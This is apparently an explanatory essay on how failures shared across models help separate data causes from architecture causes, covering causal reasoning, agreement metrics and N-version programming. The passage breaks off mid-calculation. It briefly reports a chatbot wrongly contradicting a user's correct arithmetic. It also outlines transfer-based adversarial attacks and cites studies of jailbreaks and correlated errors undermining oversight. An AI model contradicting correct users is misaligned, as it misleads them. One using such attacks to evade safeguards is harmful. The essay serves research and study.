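# Using Failures Shared Across Models to Tell Data Causes from Architecture Causes

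## The question and the terms it needs

Different machine-learning models sometimes fail on the same inputs, as when image classifiers built by separate groups mislabel the same photograph. People often take this as a sign that the fault lies in the training data rather than in the design of any one network. The strength of that inference depends on what the models have in common, since models with similar data tend to be similar in other ways too.

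*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports how a commercial image-tagging service labeled photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned the tag "cow" with high confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". The paper reports on that service alone, but suppose four other groups try the beach photograph, each with its own classifier, and all four classifiers also miss the cow. Should the groups collect different photographs or redesign their networks?

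Five networks of different design fail alike, so a flaw peculiar to one design cannot explain the pattern. Many people would blame the training photographs, since most photographed cows stand on grass. Other explanations are that the five groups trained their networks toward the same goal or started from the same earlier network, and the test photograph itself may be a poor test. Failure transfer means that a failure found on one model also occurs in another model that played no part in finding it, whatever the cause.

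### How training works and where a failure can start

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, its weights. In an image classifier, the input is the pixels of a photograph and the output is a score for each class, such as "cow" or "horse". Training sets the weights. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure. The network starts with random weights and makes predictions for some training photographs. A loss function measures how far each prediction lies from the correct label, and an optimiser then adjusts the weights so that the next predictions come out better. This cycle repeats many times. In symbols, training tries to make the following average small:

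L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training photograph and yᵢ its label, n is the number of photographs, f_θ is the network with weights θ, and ℓ is the loss on a single photograph. The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, repeats the step θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) points in the direction that raises the loss fastest and η is a small step size. Almost every symbol in these two formulas stands for something that could cause the trouble with the cow.

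The training data are the pairs of photographs and labels. They cover which examples the builders chose, how annotators labelled them, and any augmentation, meaning altered copies (cropped, mirrored or recoloured, for example) that the builders add for variety. If nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass, the network has little evidence from which to learn that cows can stand elsewhere. Five groups could all have this problem without sharing any photographs, because cows graze on grass and any collection of ordinary photographs is likely to reflect that.

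The architecture is the structure of the function f, meaning which calculations the network performs and how they connect. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel position, whereas a convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, use attention layers, which relate the parts of an input to one another. These choices make some rules easier to learn than others. For instance, Geirhos and colleagues point out that convolutions make it harder for a network to rely on where in the image an object appears.

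The training objective, L, is the quantity that training minimises. For classifiers it is most often cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Once grass alone lets the network do this for most training images of cows, also learning the animal's shape lowers the loss very little. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they find a simple predictor, and that a modified loss can force them to use more of the available information.

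The optimiser also belongs on the list, though this may be less obvious because its job seems to be only to reach a low loss quickly. Many settings of the weights can fit the same training photographs about equally well, and some may rely on grass while others rely on horns and legs. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of optimiser influences which of these solutions training reaches, and so deserves attention alongside architecture and data.

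A network's starting weights and the order in which it receives its examples are usually random, so two runs of the same program can end with different weights. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) treats starting weights and data order as two separate sources of variation in how models behave on unfamiliar inputs. A single pair of runs is weak evidence about any other factor, because the difference between them may be due to chance.

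Often, though, the starting weights are not random. Beery and colleagues built their wildlife classifiers from Inception-v3, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Starting from a pretrained network saves effort, but if all five groups in the cow example had started from the same one, a failure their classifiers shared could have come from that network. Two models count as independently trained only if they start from separate weights and neither model's weights or outputs were used to make the other.

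Language models add one more factor, the tokenizer, a program that cuts text into units from a fixed vocabulary before the network receives it. The models learn by a similar cycle, except that the input is text and the "label" is the next unit. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs", which one tokenizer may keep whole and another may split into "dog" and "s". With the split, the network can reuse what it has learned about "dog", but it must also learn what the "s" adds. The tokenizer of T5, a language model from Google, cannot represent curly brackets, which makes T5 models poorly suited to many programming languages. More training text containing curly brackets would not help, because the brackets would be lost before they reached the network.

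The tokenizer also shows how easily models come to share a part. Developers often take an existing tokenizer off the shelf: Meta's OPT models use the one made for GPT-2, and the Pythia and MPT-7B-8k models both use the one made for GPT-NeoX-20B. A common component is anything besides the data that all the tested models share, whether a tokenizer, a training objective or a type of layer such as attention. When models with a common component fail together, the data are only one of the suspects. (Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary from text of their own, so a fault in a tokenizer may go back to data after all, though not to the data on which the language model trained.)

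### When the fault lies in the test

All of these factors concern how the model is made. The test item, which consists of a photograph or question used to check the model and the official answer to it, is separate. Guo (2026) observes in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that a classifier is also marked wrong when the label used to score it is wrong. Five good classifiers would then all be marked wrong because they had all recognised the object.

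Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found real cases when they relabelled ImageNet's test photographs for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. One photograph shows a suspension bridge but is labelled "pier". Another is correctly labelled "computer mouse" but also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone, so a classifier that names the keyboard has made no real mistake. Other photographs show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The beach photograph has some of the same ambiguity. "Beach" and "water" are true of it, and they are failures only if the task was to name the animal rather than describe the scene.

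Errors in training and test labels can have the same origin, such as careless annotation, but they call for different responses. A wrong training label can change what the network learns, while a wrong test label changes only the network's score.

### Data causes and architecture causes

The claim that a failure "comes from the data" is causal, and one useful way to make it precise is to ask what would happen if the data changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the basic idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. Here, a failure has a data cause if changing the training data, with the rest of the training fixed, removes or changes the failure. It has an architecture cause if changing the structure of the network, with the data and the rest fixed, removes or changes the failure. Researchers can test for these causes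 with a swap experiment, in which they train models that differ in one factor and hold the others constant.

In the philosophical literature, a change made "in the right way" is "surgical", meaning that it can affect the outcome only through the factor under study. The encyclopedia's example of a change that isn't surgical is a drug trial in which patients recover because taking a pill raises their hopes, although the drug itself does nothing. A similar problem can arise with the cow. If a group adds 10,000 photographs of cows on beaches and the failure disappears, the new backgrounds may be the reason, but the group has also enlarged its collection and perhaps trained for longer. Replacing pasture photographs with beach photographs one for one would be a cleaner test.

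It may be impossible to swap one part of a model without changing anything else. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models with the same architecture, mix of training text and training budget, and with matching starting weights, so that only the tokenizer would differ. But tokenizers pack different amounts of text into each token. With the number of tokens fixed at about 100 billion, one model was trained on roughly 100 gigabytes of text and another on 471. Fixing the amount of text instead would have given the models different numbers of training steps, which the researchers considered a worse problem.

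Besides the data and the architecture, a failure can depend on the objective, the optimiser, the starting weights or the tokenizer, or it can come from the test item itself. Showing that a failure has no architecture cause therefore does not show that it has a data cause.

A failure can have both a data cause and an architecture cause, with no further fact about which is the real one. In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A fully connected network learns to go by position, and its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes appear in other places. Scattering the shapes across the training pictures would make position useless as a clue, so the failure has a data cause. But a convolutional network could not have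 learned to go by position, so the failure also has an architecture cause.

The definitions don't specify the size of the change, which is a weakness. With enough photographs of cows on beaches, almost any reasonable network would presumably learn to recognise them, and in that sense nearly every failure has a data cause. A claim that a failure has a data cause is therefore informative only when it specifies which photographs are added, how many, and how they affect the failure.

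### Three kinds of shared failure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes how an attacker with full access to a model can compute such a change. The calculation resembles training, except that it adjusts the pixels and holds the weights fixed. An attacker without access can train a substitute model, construct an adversarial example against it, and try that example on the real target. When this works, it needs an explanation, because the attacker fitted the change to a different model's weights.

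A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution (inputs like those the model was trained on) but fails elsewhere, in cases where the intended rule would still work. For example, an image classifier might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and then fail on an unaltered photograph of a cow somewhere without grass. Chatbots can behave in a comparable way. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, and the model replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They suspect that some feature of the prompt triggered a habit of contradicting the user, which the model had learned from examples meant to teach something else. Because a shortcut is a specific rule, researchers can often guess which pattern in the data would teach it, then remove that pattern and retrain the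 model.

Ordinary errors on the same items are probably the most common kind of shared failure. Two models are tested on the same questions, with no altered inputs and no particular rule in mind, and both get some of the same questions wrong. Some overlap will occur by chance, and some items are hard for nearly any model, so the overlap means little until one compares it with what chance would produce. Wrong test labels also weaken the argument most for this kind of failure, since they can produce agreement among models that have nothing else in common.

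### What depends on the answer

Most directly, the cause of a shared failure determines where repair effort should go. If the missed cow has a data cause, the five groups could pool their money for a better collection of photographs, which might also benefit later networks that use it. If the cause is a type of layer that all five use, the new photographs may achieve little. If it is a shared pretrained network, the groups would need to replace that network, and if it is a bad label, the test would need correcting. Murray and colleagues find some reassurance in failures that come from the training data, since developers can in principle fix a cause they can identify. That is reasonable, but it assumes they have identified the right cause, and retraining a large model to find out is expensive.

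Shared failures also weaken ensembles, a common safeguard that combines the predictions of several models, for example by majority vote. Suppose five classifiers each miss one cow in ten. If their misses were unrelated, a majority vote would miss fewer than one cow in a hundred. If all five miss the same cows, the vote still misses one in ten.

Knowing the cause of a shared failure would help in choosing an ensemble's members. Five architectures trained on the same pasture photographs offer little protection against a failure caused by the data, whereas classifiers trained on differently gathered photographs might offer more. The ensembles that are easiest to build vary neither the architecture nor the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), for instance, combines language models that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their data. Such an ensemble can average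 out errors that arise by chance in individual runs, but a failure caused by the shared data, architecture or objective is likely to remain in every member.

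## What a shared failure can show in principle

### Weighing three explanations

Failure transfer supports an explanation only if transfer was more likely under that explanation than under its rivals. Suppose a classifier misses the cow on the beach, and exactly one of three explanations is true. Under D, the cause is the training data, which has too few photographs of cows away from grass. Under S, the cause is a component the classifier shares with some other models, such as a type of layer. Under P, the cause is peculiar to this classifier, perhaps an unlucky set of starting weights.

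Bayes' rule turns the comparison into arithmetic. One multiplies the probability of each explanation, H, by the probability that H gave to what happened, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

P(H | transfer) = P(H) × P(transfer | H) / Σ P(H′) × P(transfer | H′)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that D starts with a probability of 0.4, and S and P with 0.3 each. The group then tests a second model that shares both the training data and the component. If D or S is true, this model will probably miss the cow too, with probability 0.9 rather than 1 because training is partly random. If P is true, it will miss the cow only by coincidence, with probability 0.1. Suppose it does miss the cow. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching probability of a miss gives 0.36, 0.27 and 0.03. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.66, gives updated probabilities of about 0.55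 for D, 0.41 for S and 0.05 for P.

P is now very unlikely, but D is still four-thirds as probable as S, as it was before the test, because the result was equally probable under both. D rose only because P fell. Confidence in D should go up even though no evidence yet favors the data over the component, which may be why the inference to the data is so tempting.

Suppose the group tests a third model, with the same data but without the component. The probability of failure is still 0.9 under D, but it is now only 0.1 under S, the same as under P. If the third model misses the cow, the probability of D rises to about 0.92.

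| Explanation | At the start | After the second model also fails | After the third model also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: the data | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| S: a shared component | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| P: peculiar to the first model | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

What a shared failure can show depends on which factors differ between the models, not on how many models fail. If the third model had recognised the cow, S would have risen to 0.79 and D would have dropped to 0.12. A hundred more models like the second one, all missing the cow, could never have raised D above 4/7, or about 0.57.

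The result depends on the probabilities assigned and on which explanations are listed. If the third model's replacement for the component has a similar weakness, the probability of failure under S might be 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the probability of D would then reach only 0.70. An explanation left off the list, such as the photograph being hard for almost any model, gets no probability, however well it fits the results.

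Researchers often have evidence like that from the second model. *CritICL* (2026), for instance, reports that language models of one family fail in similar ways at different sizes. The paper suggests that the cause lies partly in what these models share, including architecture, tokenizer and pretraining pipeline, but presents this as a plausible explanation that still needs a causal test.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, fine-tuned several language models on the same financial news sentences and found more widespread error correlations than among their image classifiers. They attributed this to the transformer design that all the language models share. But the models also shared their fine-tuning data, which could also explain the correlations.

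The image classifiers are better evidence about architecture. They all learned from the same photographs, so shared data cannot explain why two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors with each other but only weakly correlated errors with the other types of model.

### Agreement and difference

In *A System of Logic*, John Stuart Mill described two methods that correspond to these ways of testing models. The method of agreement compares cases in which something happens and looks for what they have in common. If they share only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or the effect. The method of difference compares a case in which something happens with a case in which it does not, where the two differ in only one other respect. Collecting models that fail together uses the method of agreement, and a swap experiment uses the method of difference. Mill held that only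 the method of difference can establish causes with certainty from direct experience.

Agreement is weaker partly because models rarely share just one circumstance. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) describes ten architectures that classified the pixels of a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths of light at each point. In one set of runs, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, and they all misclassified 1,156 of those in all five sets of runs. The models had different designs but used the same dataset, so the training data, the test labels and anything else they had in common all remain possible causes.

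Mill also pointed out that the same effect can have different causes in different cases. One network may miss the cow because it relies on grass, and another because it handles small objects badly. Testing more models makes it less plausible that each fails for a separate reason. Mill thought this was the only reason the number of cases matters. Once it is settled that the failures share a cause, a single case that lacks a suspected cause present in all the others is more informative than any number of similar cases.

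The philosopher Jonah Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, develops a similar idea using the history of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water. He wondered whether the unusual shape of those grains was responsible, but pollen from other plants moved too. That left the possibility of a vital force in living matter, until he saw the same motion in powdered minerals. On Schupbach's account, a new observation adds support when the favoured hypothesis would explain it well and a surviving rival would instead explain its absence. (Philosophers still disagree about what this kind of robustness confirms, as Lehtinen notes.)

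The experiments only need to differ in a way that matters to a rival explanation. If researchers suspect that one layer causes the failure, they can therefore learn more from a network that differs from the first only in that layer than from one that differs in a dozen other ways but keeps it.

Comparing models that differ in many ways is useful if a failure transfers between them, because the result counts against each difference as the cause. But if the failure disappears, any of those differences could be the reason, which makes the cause harder to identify.

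Sometimes nobody can retrain the models, as with many commercial systems. Mill's fallback for such situations was a joint method, which also examines cases where the effect is absent and checks that they lack the suspected cause. Here, that means finding models that recognise the cow and checking whether their training data included more varied backgrounds. This is better evidence than shared failures alone, but the successful models may also differ from the others in ways nobody has noticed.

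### Two datasets and two architectures

Changing one network's training data shows whether the data matter for that network, but they might not matter for another. To find out, researchers can train a model for each combination of two datasets and two architectures, keep everything else fixed, and test all four models on the same items. In the cow example, one dataset might contain only pasture photographs and the other a mixture of backgrounds. The table shows the percentage of beach cows that each model misses under three possible outcomes, again with invented numbers.

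| Training photographs | Network | Pure data effect | Pure architecture effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Pasture | 2 | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Mixed | 1 | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Mixed | 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a pure data effect, changing the photographs lowers the failure rate by 50 points for either network, and changing the network has no effect. With a pure architecture effect, only changing the network affects the rate. With an interaction, the effect of changing one factor depends on the other. Here, changing the photographs lowers the rate by 50 points for network 1 and not at all for network 2, so the interaction is (60 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 50 points. In the other two outcomes it is zero.

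When two factors interact, there is no unique way to divide the failure rate between them. The rate is 10% with mixed photographs and network 2, and 60% with the bad combination, which changes both. If the photographs change first, the rate stays at 10%, and changing the network then adds all 50 points. If the network changes first, changing the photographs adds all 50. Assigning 25 points to each factor would be a convention, not a finding. Someone who only wants to fix the problem can change either factor alone.

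Without an interaction, the order in which the photographs and the network are changed doesn't matter. If the four rates, in the table's order, were 60%, 40%, 30% and 10%, the photographs would account for 30 percentage points and the network for 20.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing their contributions by volume would be absurd.

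Researchers often avoid this difficulty by asking instead how much of the variation in a population is associated with each factor. The analysis of variance calculates this, but Lewontin objects that the answer depends on which population they sample.

The interaction in the table shows how large this dependence can be. Suppose nine in ten models learned from pasture photographs and half use each network, with the two factors unrelated. Architecture then accounts for about 82% of the variance in failure rates and data for about 9%. If instead half the models learned from pasture photographs and nine in ten use network 1, architecture accounts for about 9% and data for about 82%, even though each combination of data and network fails exactly as often as before.

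Figures from real experiments can be unstable too. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyzed experiments on detecting vehicle collisions and found that architecture accounted for 94% of the variance in performance. The figure dropped to 50% when the researchers took an equal number of experiments from each architecture. The philosopher Northcott extends Lewontin's critique and argues that analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength in general.

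Interactions between data and architecture also limit what a successful data experiment can rule out. Murray and colleagues contrast behaviours that models learn from training data with those that arise from architecture or optimisation. To establish causes, they use data ablations, which alter the training data and retrain the model. An ablation that removes a failure does not show that architecture was irrelevant, since the failure may have both causes, as in the stars and moons example.

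Like a change of tokenizer, a change of architecture can bring other changes with it. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) describes an experiment with three architectures, three image datasets and 50 runs of each combination. One architecture was trained with a different optimiser from the other two, and for fewer passes through the data. This may suit a study of how to compare models precisely, but a difference between the architectures could partly come from differences in their training.

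The number of combinations also doubles with each added ingredient that can be on or off. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) examines five such ingredients in small language models, which makes 32 combinations. The researchers ran 16 of them twice each. They chose the 16 to separate the effects of single ingredients and pairs from one another, but the measured effect of each ingredient still includes any joint effect of the other four. More runs of the same 16 combinations could not separate the two. Running all 32 combinations once would have taken the same number of runs, but it would have left no repeats to show how much the results vary by chance.

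### When a failure does not transfer

If a second model has the same data and architecture as the first but does not fail, then the data and architecture are not enough to produce the failure, even together. If the rest of the training was also the same, the failure must depend partly on chance, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. In the earlier calculation, this result would have raised P from 0.3 to 0.79, and D would still have been four-thirds as probable as S.

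The training data can affect a failure even when networks trained on the same data don't all share it. Suppose 40% of training runs on pasture photographs produce a network that misses the cow, compared with 5% of runs on mixed photographs. The data affect the failure rate, but two runs on the pasture photographs would still disagree about the cow 48% of the time. To detect this kind of effect, researchers need to compare failure rates over many runs.

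McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On ordinary test items, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on items that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Someone who had trained only two of these models could have found that they shared the failure or that they didn't, depending on luck.

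The same 100 models all got 526 of the 9,815 ordinary items wrong. But the models had the same data, architecture and pretrained weights, so the shared failures can't be traced to any one of them. Some of the official answers were also arguably wrong.

The order of the training examples can affect what a network learns even when the starting weights are identical. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports such a case for networks that judge whether shapes are the same. In the two setups that generalised best, most of the five runs did well on three unfamiliar test sets, while one or two did much worse on all three. That consistency suggests the weaker runs had learned a different rule.

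Other differences between runs are luck with a particular test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of runs, identical except for their random seed, whose test accuracy differed by more than one percentage point. After long training, a run's advantage on one test set was almost uncorrelated with its advantage on fresh data. So if a failure on a single photograph does not transfer, it is worth trying similar photographs before looking for a deeper explanation.

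How often models fail and which items they fail on can have different causes. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of pretraining data explained about half the variation in how often small models' safety training failed, but the prompts it failed on depended much more on the individual pretraining run.

In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) partly explain why some failures recur across runs and others do not. They trained 20 image classifiers of the same design on random subsets of one dataset and compared the features, or patterns, each had learned. The more images a feature appeared in, the more classifiers had learned it, and classifiers with more features in common tended to share more errors. A misleading pattern that is common in the data may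 therefore cause the same failure in nearly every run, while a rare one may affect only a few runs, even though both come from the data.

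## Measuring whether models fail together more than chance

If two classifiers each misclassify one photograph in ten and their failures are independent, they should both fail on about one photograph in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). But estimating the overlap to expect without a shared cause often takes more than multiplying two failure rates.

### Three measures of overlap

A popular measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced to compare image classifiers with one another and with people. It uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of two models, and let c_obs be the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were unrelated, one would expect that share to be

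c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between two raters, applied to these two quantities:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Kappa is 1 when the models fail on exactly the same items, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. Correcting for chance matters because accurate models agree often even when their failures are unrelated. Two models with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of items by chance, while two with 50% accuracy agree on 50%.

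Kappa takes no account of which wrong answers the models give. If one model calls the cow a horse and the other calls it a boat, both are simply wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measure agreement when both are wrong:

agreement when both are wrong = (items both fail with the same wrong answer) / (items both fail)

On questions with four options, models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. For a set of questions that mostly had ten options, Kim and colleagues calculated a baseline of 0.127. These baselines are too low if one wrong answer is especially tempting. If it attracts 70% of the wrong responses and the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated models would agree on about 54% of their shared failures. The measure also leaves out how often the models fail together, so two models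 that share a single failure in a thousand questions can score 100%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of information in a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as kappa:

κₚ = (q_obs − q_exp) / (1 − q_exp)

q_obs = (1/n) Σₓ Σₒ p₁(o|x) p₂(o|x)

q_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (1/n) Σₓ 1/(kₓ − 1)

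Here p₁(o|x) is the probability the first model gives to option o on question x, p̄₁ is the average probability it gives to the correct option, n is the number of questions, and kₓ is the number of options on question x. The observed part, q_obs, is the chance that the two models' answers would match if each model drew its answer from its own probabilities. The expected part assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. If a model reports only its answers, each answer it gives is assigned probability 1.

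An invented example shows how the three measures differ. Two models answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each model gets 20 questions wrong, including ten that both get wrong. The table compares the measures when the models give the same wrong answer on eight of those ten questions and when they do so on only two.

| Measure | Same wrong answer on 8 of 10 | Same wrong answer on 2 of 10 |
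|---|---|---|
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| CAPA, from answers alone | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it is sensitive to the models' confidence. If two identical models give the correct one of two options a probability of 0.6 on every question, q_obs and q_exp are both 0.52, so CAPA is zero. A low CAPA can therefore result from low confidence rather than from differences between the models.

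A high score on any of these measures would not show that two models work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that two systems use the same strategy. Another problem is that all three measures define chance as if every item were equally hard.

### Items that differ in difficulty

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. Some proposed N-version programming for critical systems such as flight controls, which takes the majority vote of several separately written programs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that such programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never communicate.

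Their argument rests on item difficulty, θ(x), which is the chance that a program drawn at random from some population fails on input x. Two programs drawn separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where p = E[θ] is the average failure rate. Independence would give p² alone. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs (apart from some that never come up) are equally difficult.

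Eckhardt and Lee offer an analogy with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins under it, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. One coin landing tails makes it more likely that the condition favours tails, even though the coins don't influence each other.

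The effect can be much larger. Suppose that 90% of test items have θ = 0.02 and the remaining 10% have θ = 0.8. Then:

- The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.098.
- Two separately drawn models both fail on 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 of the items, against 0.0096 under independence.
- For two models from the same population, the expected kappa works out as Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)), which here is about 0.62.

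On any given item, the two models' results are independent of each other, so their kappa of 0.62 is not evidence of a flaw that they share and other models lack.

Training data can be part of what makes an input difficult. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that the difficulty of an input depends on the process that produces the programs. The cow on the beach may have a θ of 0.8 among classifiers trained on pasture photographs and 0.1 among classifiers trained on varied ones. An item can be hard because the photograph is blurred, because all the models learned from similar data, or because they all share a component. The formula gives the same expected overlap whichever of these is the cause.

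Varying difficulty also limits what voting can achieve. In the example, a majority vote of three models fails on 9.1% of items, compared with 2.7% if failures were independent. Adding many more voters moves the failure rate towards 10%, slightly worse than a single model, because the majority then almost certainly fails on every hard item. Eckhardt and Lee found similar effects, including an example where it took 17 programs to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, when five would have been enough if failures were independent.

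### Models built by different methods

All of this assumes that both models come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs developed by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B, then

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

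The covariance is positive if the same items tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if items that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independence predicts.

To see the range, suppose models of types A and B each find 10% of items hard and the rest easy, with the same difficulties as above, but the hard items may differ between the two types.

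| Hard items of types A and B | Both models fail | κ |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 6.4% | 0.62 |
| Half the same | 3.4% | 0.28 |
| None the same | 0.35% | −0.07 |

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They report that Littlewood and Miller found one in data from an earlier experiment, but call that case rather contrived.

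To separate data causes from architecture causes, researchers can train models of two architectures, A and B, on the same data and measure the overlap in failures between two A models, between two B models, and between one of each. If all three overlaps are about equal, the same items are probably hard for both architectures, and the difference between the architectures matters little to these failures. If the overlap is much lower between architectures than within them, some of the difficulty is specific to each architecture. A single kappa between an A model and a B model cannot distinguish these cases, because there is no same-architecture kappa to compare it with.

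### Separately written programs

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether a hypothetical anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests.

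Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed together. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. In their preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, which is evidence against local teaching as the explanation.

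The faults show that programs, and by extension models, can share a flaw but rarely fail together, or fail together because of different flaws. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a later paper by Knight and Leveson, adds that many coincident failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

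Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students had attacked their experiment. The critics objected that the development method was casual, the testing was inadequate and the task was small, and said their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had published no test of independence, and that the programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment were more reliable than those for which the critics had published failure rates. They also pointed out that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, with one of the critics on its team, had reached the same conclusion as they had.

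Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failing programs produce similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that the system still does not deliver the correct output when most of its programs fail, even if they fail in different ways. Agreement when both models are wrong measures whether their wrong outputs match, which kappa does not.

They rejected independence for only one problem, and that conclusion has held up well. They did not claim that voting is useless. Majority votes of three of their programs failed about 0.004% of the time on average, far less often than single programs. How often programs fail together also seems to depend on how people write them. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Cai and others in which better training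 and stable specifications greatly reduced the number of coincident failures.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used models from several companies and obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. On a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which the researchers could calculate a correlation, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

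Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible confounder, along with related models and the common specification. The models behind these agents probably learned from much of the same code and text. But the students of 1986 had no such training data, and their programs also failed together far more often than independence predicts. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the problem itself.

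### Failures collected on one model

Researchers often begin with a list of failures found on one model and then try them on another. This list is not a fair sample of the test items, because hard items are more likely to get onto it. In the example with θ = 0.02 and θ = 0.8, hard items make up 10% of the test but 82% of the first model's failures. A second model from the same population fails on

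E[θ²] / E[θ] = 0.064 / 0.098 ≈ 66%

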